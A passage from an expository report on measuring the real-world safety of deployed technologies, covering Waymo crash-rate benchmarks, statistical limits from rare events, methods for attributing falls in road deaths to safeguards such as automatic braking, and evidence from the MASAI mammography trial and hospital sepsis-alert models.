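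Another mistake is to compare the number of Waymo cars that crashed with the number of human crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look 1.8 times as dangerous if an analyst compared its crashed vehicles per million miles with the crash rate of 1.9.

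All these benchmarks average over everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That makes them the right comparison for estimating how harm changes when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. They don't show whether Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person, and researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such people because nobody records how many miles they drive. The benchmarks on Waymo's page also cover only surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, have prepared benchmarks for freeways, but the company says it has too few freeway miles to use them yet.

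### Crashes without mileage

None of this evidence applies to other operators, because they hadn't published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues considered 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes reportable or possibly reportable. That could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on whether the cars had driven 50 million miles or half a million.

Robotaxi companies once had to file their mileage with California, which made a limited comparison between companies possible. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used these filings for San Francisco. It found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless pilot, 58.6 for Cruise's pilot and 63.9 for Cruise's commercial service. These rates include even trivial contacts and are based on only about 14 Waymo crashes and 44 Cruise crashes. Still, a fourfold difference is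 hard to attribute to chance, and it is a good reason not to assume that one company's safety record applies to another's cars. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

Researchers can also compare the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint also by Jang, does this for every company that files federal reports. It compares 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, using several definitions of a reportable crash. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

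For Waymo at least, the smaller shares probably reflect lower crash rates, because the mileage-based studies found large reductions in single-vehicle and intersection crashes. The shares alone wouldn't be enough to show this. If other drivers started running into robotaxis twice as often, every other type of crash would make up a smaller share even though its rate hadn't changed.

Jang also applied quasi-induced exposure to rear-end crashes. Driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead 0.12 times as often as another vehicle struck them from behind (95% range, 0.05 to 0.23), while the ratio for human drivers was 1. Abrupt braking could distort this ratio by causing more hits from behind, as it could for AEB, but Waymo's cars don't appear to be hit more often per mile than others. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into other vehicles 91% less often per mile and were hit from behind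 40% less often, although the second figure could be due to chance. The ratio therefore probably understates the benefit slightly.

Towing was a poor measure of crash severity. In the full set of 2,450 crashes, only the driverless car was towed in 791, and only the other vehicle in 159. Driverless cars are usually the ones hit, often while stationary, so damage alone wouldn't explain this difference. Operators send a tow truck when a car can't resume driving itself, for example because a bump has knocked a sensor out of alignment. If an analyst counts a tow of any vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appear to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but no reversing crashes remain if only tows of the other vehicle count.

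The preprint also measured how empty cars affect severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that met its severity threshold, compared with 66% of the human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. That share applies only to how often a crash hurts someone, and not to Waymo's overall safety benefit, which also depends on how often crashes happen. Cars with passengers may also take different routes from empty ones, which could explain part of the difference between them.

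The crash classifications may be unreliable because a language model made them from descriptions written by the companies. When Jang checked the model against the fixed fields on the forms, it agreed on the crash type 74% of the time. It identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the driverless car was the striking vehicle, apparently because its classifications followed the companies' wording. The rear-end ratio therefore comes from the fixed fields.

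### How many miles rare harm requires

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. Teoh and colleagues found none in the 50 million driverless miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A driverless fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33).

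A simple rule shows how much can be concluded from an absence of events. If harm occurs at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The upper limit for r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.0 and r = 3/n

This is called the rule of three. The two-sided range for zero claims used 3.7, but this limit uses 3.0 because it is one-sided, with the whole 5% on one side.

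American roads have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. For 3/n to be that low, a driverless fleet must drive about 270 million miles (n) without a death. Each death increases the distance required.

| Deaths observed | Upper limit on the average number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |
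| 3 | 7.8 | 705 million |

Small improvements take far longer to demonstrate. If driverless cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile, researchers would need to observe about 77 deaths before the 95% range excluded the human rate. At 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take nearly 9 billion miles of driving.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gets the units wrong when it states that zero deaths in 7.14 million miles gives an upper limit of about 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 0.42 per million miles, which is 42 per 100 million. If the published figure were right, Waymo would already have proved itself safer than human drivers, but the correct limit is 38 times the human rate.

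Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the distance in the first row of the table, but Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says there are too few miles to test deaths alone. The distance needed also depends on the benchmark. The national rate counts people killed and includes freeways, while the rate for Waymo's areas counts vehicles in fatal crashes, excludes freeways and is twice as high. Against the second rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

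### What a software update does to the evidence

A fleet takes years to drive such distances, and its software changes in the meantime. Human driving in a city changes slowly, so last year's claims are a good guide to this year's. Jang describes each software release as an abrupt change in the risk being insured, because a release can change how every car in the fleet behaves at once.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that researchers have long pooled different versions of automatic braking, and that splitting the data by release would leave too little for each one. Recent releases also have the most weight, since Waymo has driven more than a third of its total miles since the end of 2025. Pooling is a fair way to judge whether the programme has reduced harm so far, but a passenger or regulator wants to know about the release now on the road, and a pooled result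 can hide a problem with it.

Suppose a new release drives 50 million miles and causes serious injuries as often as human drivers do, which is about 11 crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate. Adding these to the existing record gives about 14 crashes, compared with 69 expected. The page would still show an 80% reduction, although the current software had no benefit.

The cumulative reduction in serious-injury crashes can also rise without any change in the cars. It was 92% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million according to Waymo (2026), and is now 95%. At the present benchmark rate, each percentage corresponds to about three crashes. The increase may therefore have happened only because Waymo added miles without adding serious crashes. The latest count may also be missing some serious crashes, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it has obtained the police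 report.

Comparing one year with the next avoids pooling them but gives a less precise estimate. In the institute's data, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, with a 95% range of 0.38 to 1.19, so the software may have improved by more than half or become slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues take some reassurance from earlier studies, which found reductions of 64% for Google's test cars and 55% for Waymo. These results suggest that no release has been disastrous, but the studies used different methods, so they can't show a trend.

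Changes in safety show up first in frequent, less serious crashes. At Waymo's average rate, 50 million miles of driving produce about 34 injury crashes, so a software update that doubled the rate would soon be noticeable. The same distance produces fewer than one serious-injury crash, and a doubling of that rate would probably go unnoticed. Injury crashes therefore serve as a surrogate for deaths. Like any surrogate, they can mislead, because an update could reduce minor collisions while making rare severe ones more likely.

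Actuaries have a compromise between pooling everything and starting again, called credibility weighting. The estimate for a new release combines its own record with that of earlier ones, and its own record gets more weight as evidence accumulates. In a simplified version of Jang's model, which was designed for cities but works the same way for releases, the weight is:

Z = nτ² / (nτ² + 1)

Here n is the number of crashes observed with the new release, and τ is how much the logarithm of the crash rate typically varies between releases. Suppose a new release has had 10 crashes, twice as many as the earlier rate would predict. If τ is 0.3, its own record gets a weight of 0.47, and the best estimate is that it crashes 39% more often than its predecessors (2^0.47 ≈ 1.39). If τ is 0.5, the weight is 0.71 and the estimate rises to 64%. Outsiders can't tell which value of τ is more accurate unless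 Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage separately for each release.

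## Attributing a change in harm over time to a technology

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024, although people drove 0.9% more miles (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). During the year, new cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) and other crash-avoidance features replaced older cars without them, but this timing alone doesn't show that the features caused the fall.

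In Trucknews' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy credits other causes for the decline: police action against dangerous foreign truck drivers, campaigns against drunk and distracted driving, and an effort to make new cars more affordable. The national total is equally consistent with all of these explanations.

Comparing cars with and without a feature avoids much of this problem, but it isn't always possible. A safeguard may reach everyone at once, or protect people who don't use it. Researchers then have to work out how much of a change in harm over time the safeguard caused.

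### How much one feature could contribute

A rough calculation shows whether an explanation is even large enough:

reduction in total harm = share of exposure with the safeguard × share of harm it targets × effectiveness

For AEB, the least certain of these is how much American driving takes place in cars that have it. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, cites a survey in which up to 28% of German vehicles had active braking systems in 2023. PARTS estimated that AEB prevents 41.8% of serious or fatal injuries in crashes into the vehicle ahead. Assume that a quarter of road deaths happen in crashes AEB is built for. This is generous, because many of those deaths would be pedestrians, for whom the PARTS estimate was only 10%. If the American share matched the German one, AEB would reduce deaths by:

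0.28 × 0.25 × 0.418 ≈ 2.9%

That is the total benefit compared with having no AEB. AEB's contribution to the fall in deaths between 2024 and 2025 depends only on how much the equipped share grew in that year. If it grew by 10 percentage points, which is probably too high, deaths would fall by about 1%, which would account for roughly 400 of the 2,614 fewer deaths. Even if lane features target half of all deaths and prevent 12% of them, another 10 points of adoption would reduce deaths by only 0.6%.

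For automatic emergency braking (AEB) to explain the whole 6.7% fall, about 64% of all driving would have had to move from cars without it to cars with it in a single year (0.067 / (0.25 × 0.418)). So AEB can't have caused most of the fall. A benefit of 1% a year would be almost impossible to see in the national total, which rose by 10.8% in 2021 and fell by 4.3% in 2024.

### Projecting the earlier trend

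An interrupted time series uses the past as the benchmark. The researcher fits a trend to the harm recorded before the safeguard arrived, extends it, and compares it with what happened afterwards. A common version is:

log(expected harm) = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × after + b₃ × time since introduction

"After" is 0 before the safeguard is deployed and 1 from then on. The coefficient b₂ is the immediate change, and b₃ is the change in slope. With monthly data, the model also needs to include terms for the season and account for the fact that one unusually bad month often follows another.

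The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. American road deaths show how easily this can fail. A straight line fitted to the 2016–19 totals falls by about 500 deaths a year and predicts about 33,400 for 2025. The estimated total for 2025 is 10% higher than that. A line fitted to 2021–24 falls by about 1,360 a year and predicts about 38,150, and the estimated total is 4% lower. An analyst could conclude that 2025 was unusually deadly or unusually safe, depending on whether the line was fitted to years before or after the jump in deaths during the pandemic.

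In 2014, when few cars had automatic emergency braking (AEB), 1.08 people died per 100 million vehicle miles, compared with 1.10 in 2025. The 2025 rate might have been higher without AEB, so this comparison isn't evidence that AEB failed.

This design works best for a safeguard that reaches all its users on a known date, such as a software update. AEB spreads gradually as people replace their cars, so there is no sharp break to estimate by regression.

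### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences adds a second group that didn't get the safeguard, and uses its change over the same period to estimate what would have happened anyway:

effect = (change in the group with the safeguard) − (change in the group without it)

Here are invented rates for two cities, in injuries per million miles. Only City A introduces the safeguard.

| | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
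|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 50 | 36 | −14 | 0.72 |
| City B | 40 | 32 | −8 | 0.80 |

City A's rate fell by 6 more than City B's. If City A's rate would otherwise have fallen by 8, as City B's did, from 50 to 42, the effectiveness is 6/42, or 14%. The researcher could instead assume that both cities' rates would have fallen by the same percentage. City A's benchmark is then 40, and the effectiveness is 10% (1 − 0.72/0.80). Both calculations assume parallel trends, the first in absolute numbers and the second in percentages, and they agree only if the two groups start at the same rate. Evans used the percentage version for antilock brakes.

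The estimated effect of a safeguard can depend heavily on the comparison group. Suppose Iowa had introduced a safeguard at the start of 2025. By NHTSA's estimates, its road deaths fell from 356 to 260, or 27%. Deaths in neighbouring Illinois didn't change, so a comparison with Illinois would give an effectiveness of 27%. In Minnesota, another neighbour, deaths fell by 22%, so a comparison with Minnesota would give only 6%. A researcher would need many earlier years of data to see which neighbour's road deaths usually follow the same trend as Iowa's. The reason for Iowa's timing would also matter, because states often adopt a measure after a bad year, and a bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whether or not the measure works.

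A comparison group also can't account for another change that affects only the group with the safeguard. NHTSA had this problem when it studied whether LED brake lights, which light up faster than ordinary bulbs, prevent rear-end crashes. It compared rear impacts with frontal impacts before and after each model switched to LEDs. Trailer-Body Builders' *NHTSA's report shows mixed results on LEDs* reports a statistically significant 3.6% overall reduction in rear impacts. But NHTSA declined to draw a firm conclusion because all 17 models had their rear lights rearranged or the whole vehicle redesigned at the same time, and those changes could also have caused the reduction.

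### Rollouts that reach places at different times

If a company introduces a safeguard in one city in March, another in September and a third the next year, the cities that don't have it yet can serve as a comparison for those that do. A recession or a mild winter is then much less likely to be mistaken for the safeguard's effect, because it would have to reach each city on the same schedule. This design assumes that the order of the cities is unrelated to where harm was already falling. If the company launches first in the cities where conditions are improving fastest, the safeguard will look more effective than it is.

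A less obvious error comes from using cities that already have the safeguard as comparisons for cities that adopt it later. In an invented example, the safeguard reduces harm by 10% in its first year and 20% in its second.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (starts in Year 1) | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| City B (starts in Year 2) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between Years 1 and 2, harm falls by 10% in City B, which has just started using the safeguard, and by 11% in City A, where the safeguard is still improving. Using City A as the comparison gives a rate ratio of 1.01 (0.90 / 0.889), as if the safeguard had slightly increased harm in City B. A standard regression can include such comparisons without the analyst noticing. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing each city only with cities that don't have the safeguard yet.

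When only one place has the safeguard, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places chosen to match its past rates of harm. Suppose a city had 50 injuries per million miles two years before the safeguard and 46 the year before. No other city matches, but one had 60 and 56, and another had 40 and 36. Weighting these two equally gives 50 and 46. If they record 54 and 34 after the first city adopts the safeguard, its benchmark is 44. An actual rate of 40 would mean an effectiveness of 9%.

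This method assumes that a mixture of other cities that matched the city before the safeguard would have kept matching it afterwards. Two years of data are far too few to support that assumption, because with enough cities to choose from, some mixture will match by luck. To judge how often luck alone produces such a gap, researchers repeat the calculation for each city without the safeguard, as if it had one. If the safeguard had no effect, the chance that its city would show the largest gap among 20 cities is about 1 in 20. This test is weak when the harm is rare. The District of Columbia's road deaths fell from 47 to an estimated 25 in 2025, while Hawaii's rose from 102 to 129, so a safeguard in a place that small would need a very large effect to stand out.

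### The third brake light

Random assignment removes the need to find a matching group. If chance decides which cars get a safeguard, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. The usual weaknesses are that the trial is too small or that its results don't carry over to wider use. The third brake light, mounted in the centre at about rear-window height, illustrates the second problem.

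Researchers first tried the high-mounted brake light on company fleets, where the fleet's owner rather than the driver decides which cars have the light. A trial with taxis found 54% fewer "relevant" rear-end impacts, apparently those in which the light could have helped. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) then reported a similar reduction, 53%, in a trial of 5,400 telephone company cars, half with the light and half without, which covered 55 million miles in a year. The United States required the light on new cars from the 1986 model year.

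The effect was much smaller on ordinary roads. NHTSA compared 1986 cars with 1985 cars, most of which lacked the light, in police-reported crashes from the summer of 1986. The newer cars were 22% less likely to be struck from behind while braking. *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data* (Kahane, 1989) found smaller reductions a year later. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) used insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 and adjusted for the cars' ages. The longest federal study was *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998).

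| Evidence | Crashes counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trial | "Relevant" rear-end impacts | 54% |
| Telephone company trial | "Relevant" rear-end impacts | 53% |
| NHTSA, summer 1986 | Struck from behind while braking | 22% |
| Kahane, 1987 | Struck from behind, two-vehicle crashes | 10% |
| Kahane, 1987 | Struck from behind, crashes of three or more vehicles | 15% |
| Farmer, 1986–91 | Rear-end collisions in insurance claims | 5% |
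| Kahane and Hertz, 1989–95 | All rear impacts | 4.3% |

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. A brake light can't help when the car in front isn't braking, so the percentage reduction is smaller when a study includes every rear impact. But this would explain the whole gap only if 8% of all rear impacts were "relevant" (4.3 / 53), which is hard to believe. NHTSA's first study also found a 22% reduction for cars that were braking, and those impacts should be close to what the trials counted.

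The other main explanation is novelty. During the trials, hardly any other cars had a third light, so it may have caught the attention of drivers behind. Once most cars had one, drivers got used to it. The decline during the first few years after the mandate fits this explanation, although the studies used different data and methods. If it is right, the trials may have correctly measured the light's effect while it was rare, but they couldn't measure its effect once it was common, which was what mattered for the mandate.

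Kahane's results also show how risky it is to explain an early pattern. In early data, the light seemed to work better in pile-ups, possibly because drivers could see the light on the car two ahead. In the long-term data, the pattern reversed. In Florida, for example, the light reduced rear impacts by 6.5% in two-vehicle crashes and 2.3% in crashes involving more vehicles.

A small percentage reduction in a common harm can still be worthwhile. Kahane and Hertz estimated that cars and light trucks suffered rear damage in about 3.2 million crashes a year, so a 4.3% reduction would prevent about 137,000 of them.

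### Munich's taxis and risk compensation

Drivers can also respond to a safeguard in their own car by driving less carefully. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. If a car protects them better, their risk of injury at any given speed is lower, so they drive faster. Occupants would then be more likely to survive each crash, but there would be more crashes, and some of the harm would fall on pedestrians. Peltzman concluded that the safety standards the United States had introduced in the 1960s had not reduced total road deaths.

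The size of such a response can be written as a feedback term, f:

actual reduction = expected reduction × (1 + f)

f is 0 if drivers don't change their behaviour and −0.5 if their changes cancel half the benefit. Peltzman's conclusion amounts to an f of −1, a full offset. If f is below −1, the safeguard does net harm.

The Munich taxi study tested a related theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they accept constant. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the study, in which researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes (ABS). They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had about the same overall crash rate but different kinds of crashes. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including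 paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in some conditions.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that reckless drivers had chosen ABS, which makes this some of the best evidence for risk compensation. But it doesn't prove that riskier driving cancelled out the whole benefit of ABS. If ABS prevented 10% of crashes, a trial would need about 1,400 crashes in total to distinguish that effect from chance, and one city's taxis take a long time to have that many. The different mix of crashes could also have a mechanical cause, since a taxi that stops sooner is easier to hit from behind.

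The evidence from other studies of ABS is mixed. *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems* (Burton, Delaney and colleagues, 2004) describes an American study in which cars with ABS ran into the vehicle ahead 23% more often on dry roads, give or take 15 percentage points. The brakes themselves do not easily explain this increase, because they worked slightly better than ordinary brakes on dry concrete. Burton and colleagues concluded that drivers' behaviour probably explains some, but not all, of the disappointing results for ABS.

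*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001), a roadside study usually cited as evidence against risk compensation, measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles on four Ohio highways. The average difference between cars with and without antilock brakes (ABS) was 0.4 mph, which was not significant after adjustment for the site, the road surface and the car's age. Adjusting for age matters because newer cars were faster and more often had ABS. Mazzae and colleagues also compared only the drivers above each speed and reported no significant difference in any of these groups, but their own figures show statistically significant differences for drivers doing at least 66, 67, 68 or 69 mph. Those tests don't appear to adjust for the car's age, so they aren't strong evidence of compensation, but the result is less clear-cut than the report's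 summary suggests. The study also covered only daylight driving on divided highways and didn't measure how closely people followed the car ahead.

Whether drivers compensate for a safeguard seems to depend on whether they notice it. In a Canadian experiment that Mazzae and colleagues describe, people on a closed course drove faster with ABS if they had practised hard braking with it, but not significantly faster if they had only heard about its benefits. In an NHTSA test where a foam car suddenly blocked the road, 69% of drivers on dry pavement didn't brake hard enough to activate ABS or lock the wheels. Many owners may therefore never feel the system work.

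The later evidence doesn't support full offset as a general rule. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that child-resistant packaging had saved more than 700 children from fatal poisoning, even though parents could have responded by leaving medicines within reach. Kahane and Dang eventually found that ABS reduced cars' involvement in crashes of all severities by 6%. The Mazda study found 9% fewer claims for injuries to other people with AEB, and these are the people Peltzman expected to suffer. Users may have compensated somewhat by taking less care, but these figures already include the effects of that.

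### Checks that make a cause more believable

Without a randomised trial, a researcher can still test whether harm changed in the way the safeguard would change it. Harm that the safeguard can't affect should stay the same. Mazda's turning headlights passed this check, but the Nissan Rogue's partial automation failed it. For the fall in road deaths in 2025, one could look at deaths among motorcyclists who ran off the road alone. If these fell as much as deaths in rear-end crashes, automatic emergency braking in cars is unlikely to be the reason. The check can miss another cause that affects only the targeted harm, such as a campaign against following too closely.

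The effect should also grow with adoption. If AEB prevents half of crashes into the vehicle ahead, a region where 20% of driving is in cars with AEB should have 10% fewer of these crashes than it would without AEB, and a region at 40% should have 20% fewer. Adoption rises smoothly, but deaths fell unevenly in 2025. They were 12% lower in June than in June 2024, but only 1.7% lower in July than a year earlier, and the number of cars with AEB can't have changed enough in a month to explain the difference. Even if crashes fell steadily as adoption rose, AEB might not be the cause, because other improvements, such as stronger car bodies, spread through the fleet at the same pace.

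Timing is the last check. If a safeguard reduces harm, the harm should start to fall only after people switch it on, and soon after unless the harm takes years to develop. This is easier to test with software than with hardware, because a company can turn a feature on for some users on a randomly chosen date, and sometimes turn it off again. If harm falls, rises and falls again as the feature is turned on, off and on again, any other cause would have to follow the same schedule. But turning off a safeguard that seems to work exposes people to harm, so it is usually better to randomise the order in which people first receive it.

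## Patient outcomes as evidence for medical AI

Medicine is the main field outside transport in which researchers have used records of harm to study deployed AI. Hospital records and registers include deaths and diagnoses whether or not software played a part, and medical researchers are used to running randomized trials. The best example so far is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening.

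### Random assignment in breast cancer screening

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

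The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The safeguard in this trial is therefore the software and the radiologists together, and the results don't show what the software would do alone.

In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that difference just missed statistical significance. In the full trial, radiologists detected 29% more cancers with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that their reading workload fell by 44%.

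| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

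### Why interval cancers are closer to harm

The number of cancers detected is a surrogate for patient outcomes. A screening programme can raise it by finding dangerous tumours early, but also by finding tumours that grow so slowly they would never have harmed the woman, who then has treatment she didn't need. The number also depends directly on the software under test.

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are typically more aggressive, according to Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial. Each one is also diagnosed later than the woman would have wanted, and whether it is recorded does not depend on the screening software. The trial therefore used the interval cancer rate as its primary outcome.

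The trial's sensitivity figures show how much the choice of measure matters. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers detected at screening / (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

The rates in the table imply about 338 cancers detected with AI support and 262 without it, so the two sensitivities are 338 / (338 + 82) and 262 / (262 + 93). If AI support had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections, and the rest comes from fewer interval cancers.

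Screening detected about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly chosen groups should develop about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Many of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found after the trial's follow-up ended, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert position paper, interprets the extra detections as a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but some small invasive tumours grow too slowly to cause harm. The next screening round would help to settle the question, because if the software only brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find.

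Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, since others start or become visible after the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). If that share were the same in Sweden, even perfect human reading would prevent less than a third of interval cancers.

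Software may be able to go further, because it can respond to patterns that radiologists don't see. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) tested two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on past Norwegian mammograms. The MASAI version, 1.7, gave its highest score to 45.0% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer, although a radiologist might still not have called those women back. The newer version gave the highest score to more of the cancers that screening had already detected (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5%). A developer who looked only at the screen-detected cancers would think the update had made the software better at preventing missed cancers.

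### What a non-inferior result means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as less work for radiologists. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading met this requirement.

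AI-supported reading narrowly passed the non-inferiority test. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have moved the upper limit to about 1.21, above the margin of 1.2. The margin is also a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. If a later product only had to be non-inferior to AI-supported reading, with the same margin, the total permitted increase could reach 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

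The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more, so the result doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. If it had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

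The fall in aggressive subtypes was larger, at 27%, but is based on only 43 cancers against 59. The same approximation gives a range of 0.49 to 1.08 for that ratio, and Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptions. A trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. That is eleven times as many as MASAI had, and would require more than a million women. Showing an effect on deaths from breast cancer would take even longer, and MASAI has not reported one.

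Even so, this is stronger evidence than most AI safeguards have. A large randomised trial found that radiologists could do 44% less reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

### Sepsis alerts and the speed of the response

Sepsis, organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals run software that scans patient records and alerts staff to likely cases. Unlike a mammogram reading, an alert helps the patient only if staff act on it within hours.

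The best-known evidence that such alerts save lives is a 2022 study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The mortality analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), a review, reports that after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% range, 1.7 to 5.1) when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

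All these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may go unanswered because the care team is small or overwhelmed, which could affect survival with or without the alert.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the alert itself does nothing, and there are 100 sepsis patients on quiet wards, where 14% die, and 100 on busy wards, where 20% die. Staff answer 90 alerts within three hours on the quiet wards and 40 on the busy ones.

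| | Quiet-ward patients | Busy-ward patients | Expected deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered within 3 hours | 90 | 40 | 20.6 | 15.8% |
| Answered later | 10 | 60 | 13.4 | 19.1% |

In this example, mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts staff answered quickly, the same difference as in the TREWS study, even though no alert saved anyone. The example doesn't show that the TREWS result is wrong, and the researchers adjusted for as many factors as they could, but a ward's workload at 3 a.m. is hard to work out from a patient's chart. Bias could also make quick responses look less beneficial than they are, if staff respond fastest to the patients who look most ill. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, calls the study a "trial" that showed reduced mortality, which overstates the evidence because nobody randomised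 the alerts or the responses.

### A widely used model that missed most cases

Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct.

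Epic had reported better figures. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which was a problem because a doctor who orders antibiotics for a suspected infection already knows what the alert is supposed to reveal. The 2026 commentary reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

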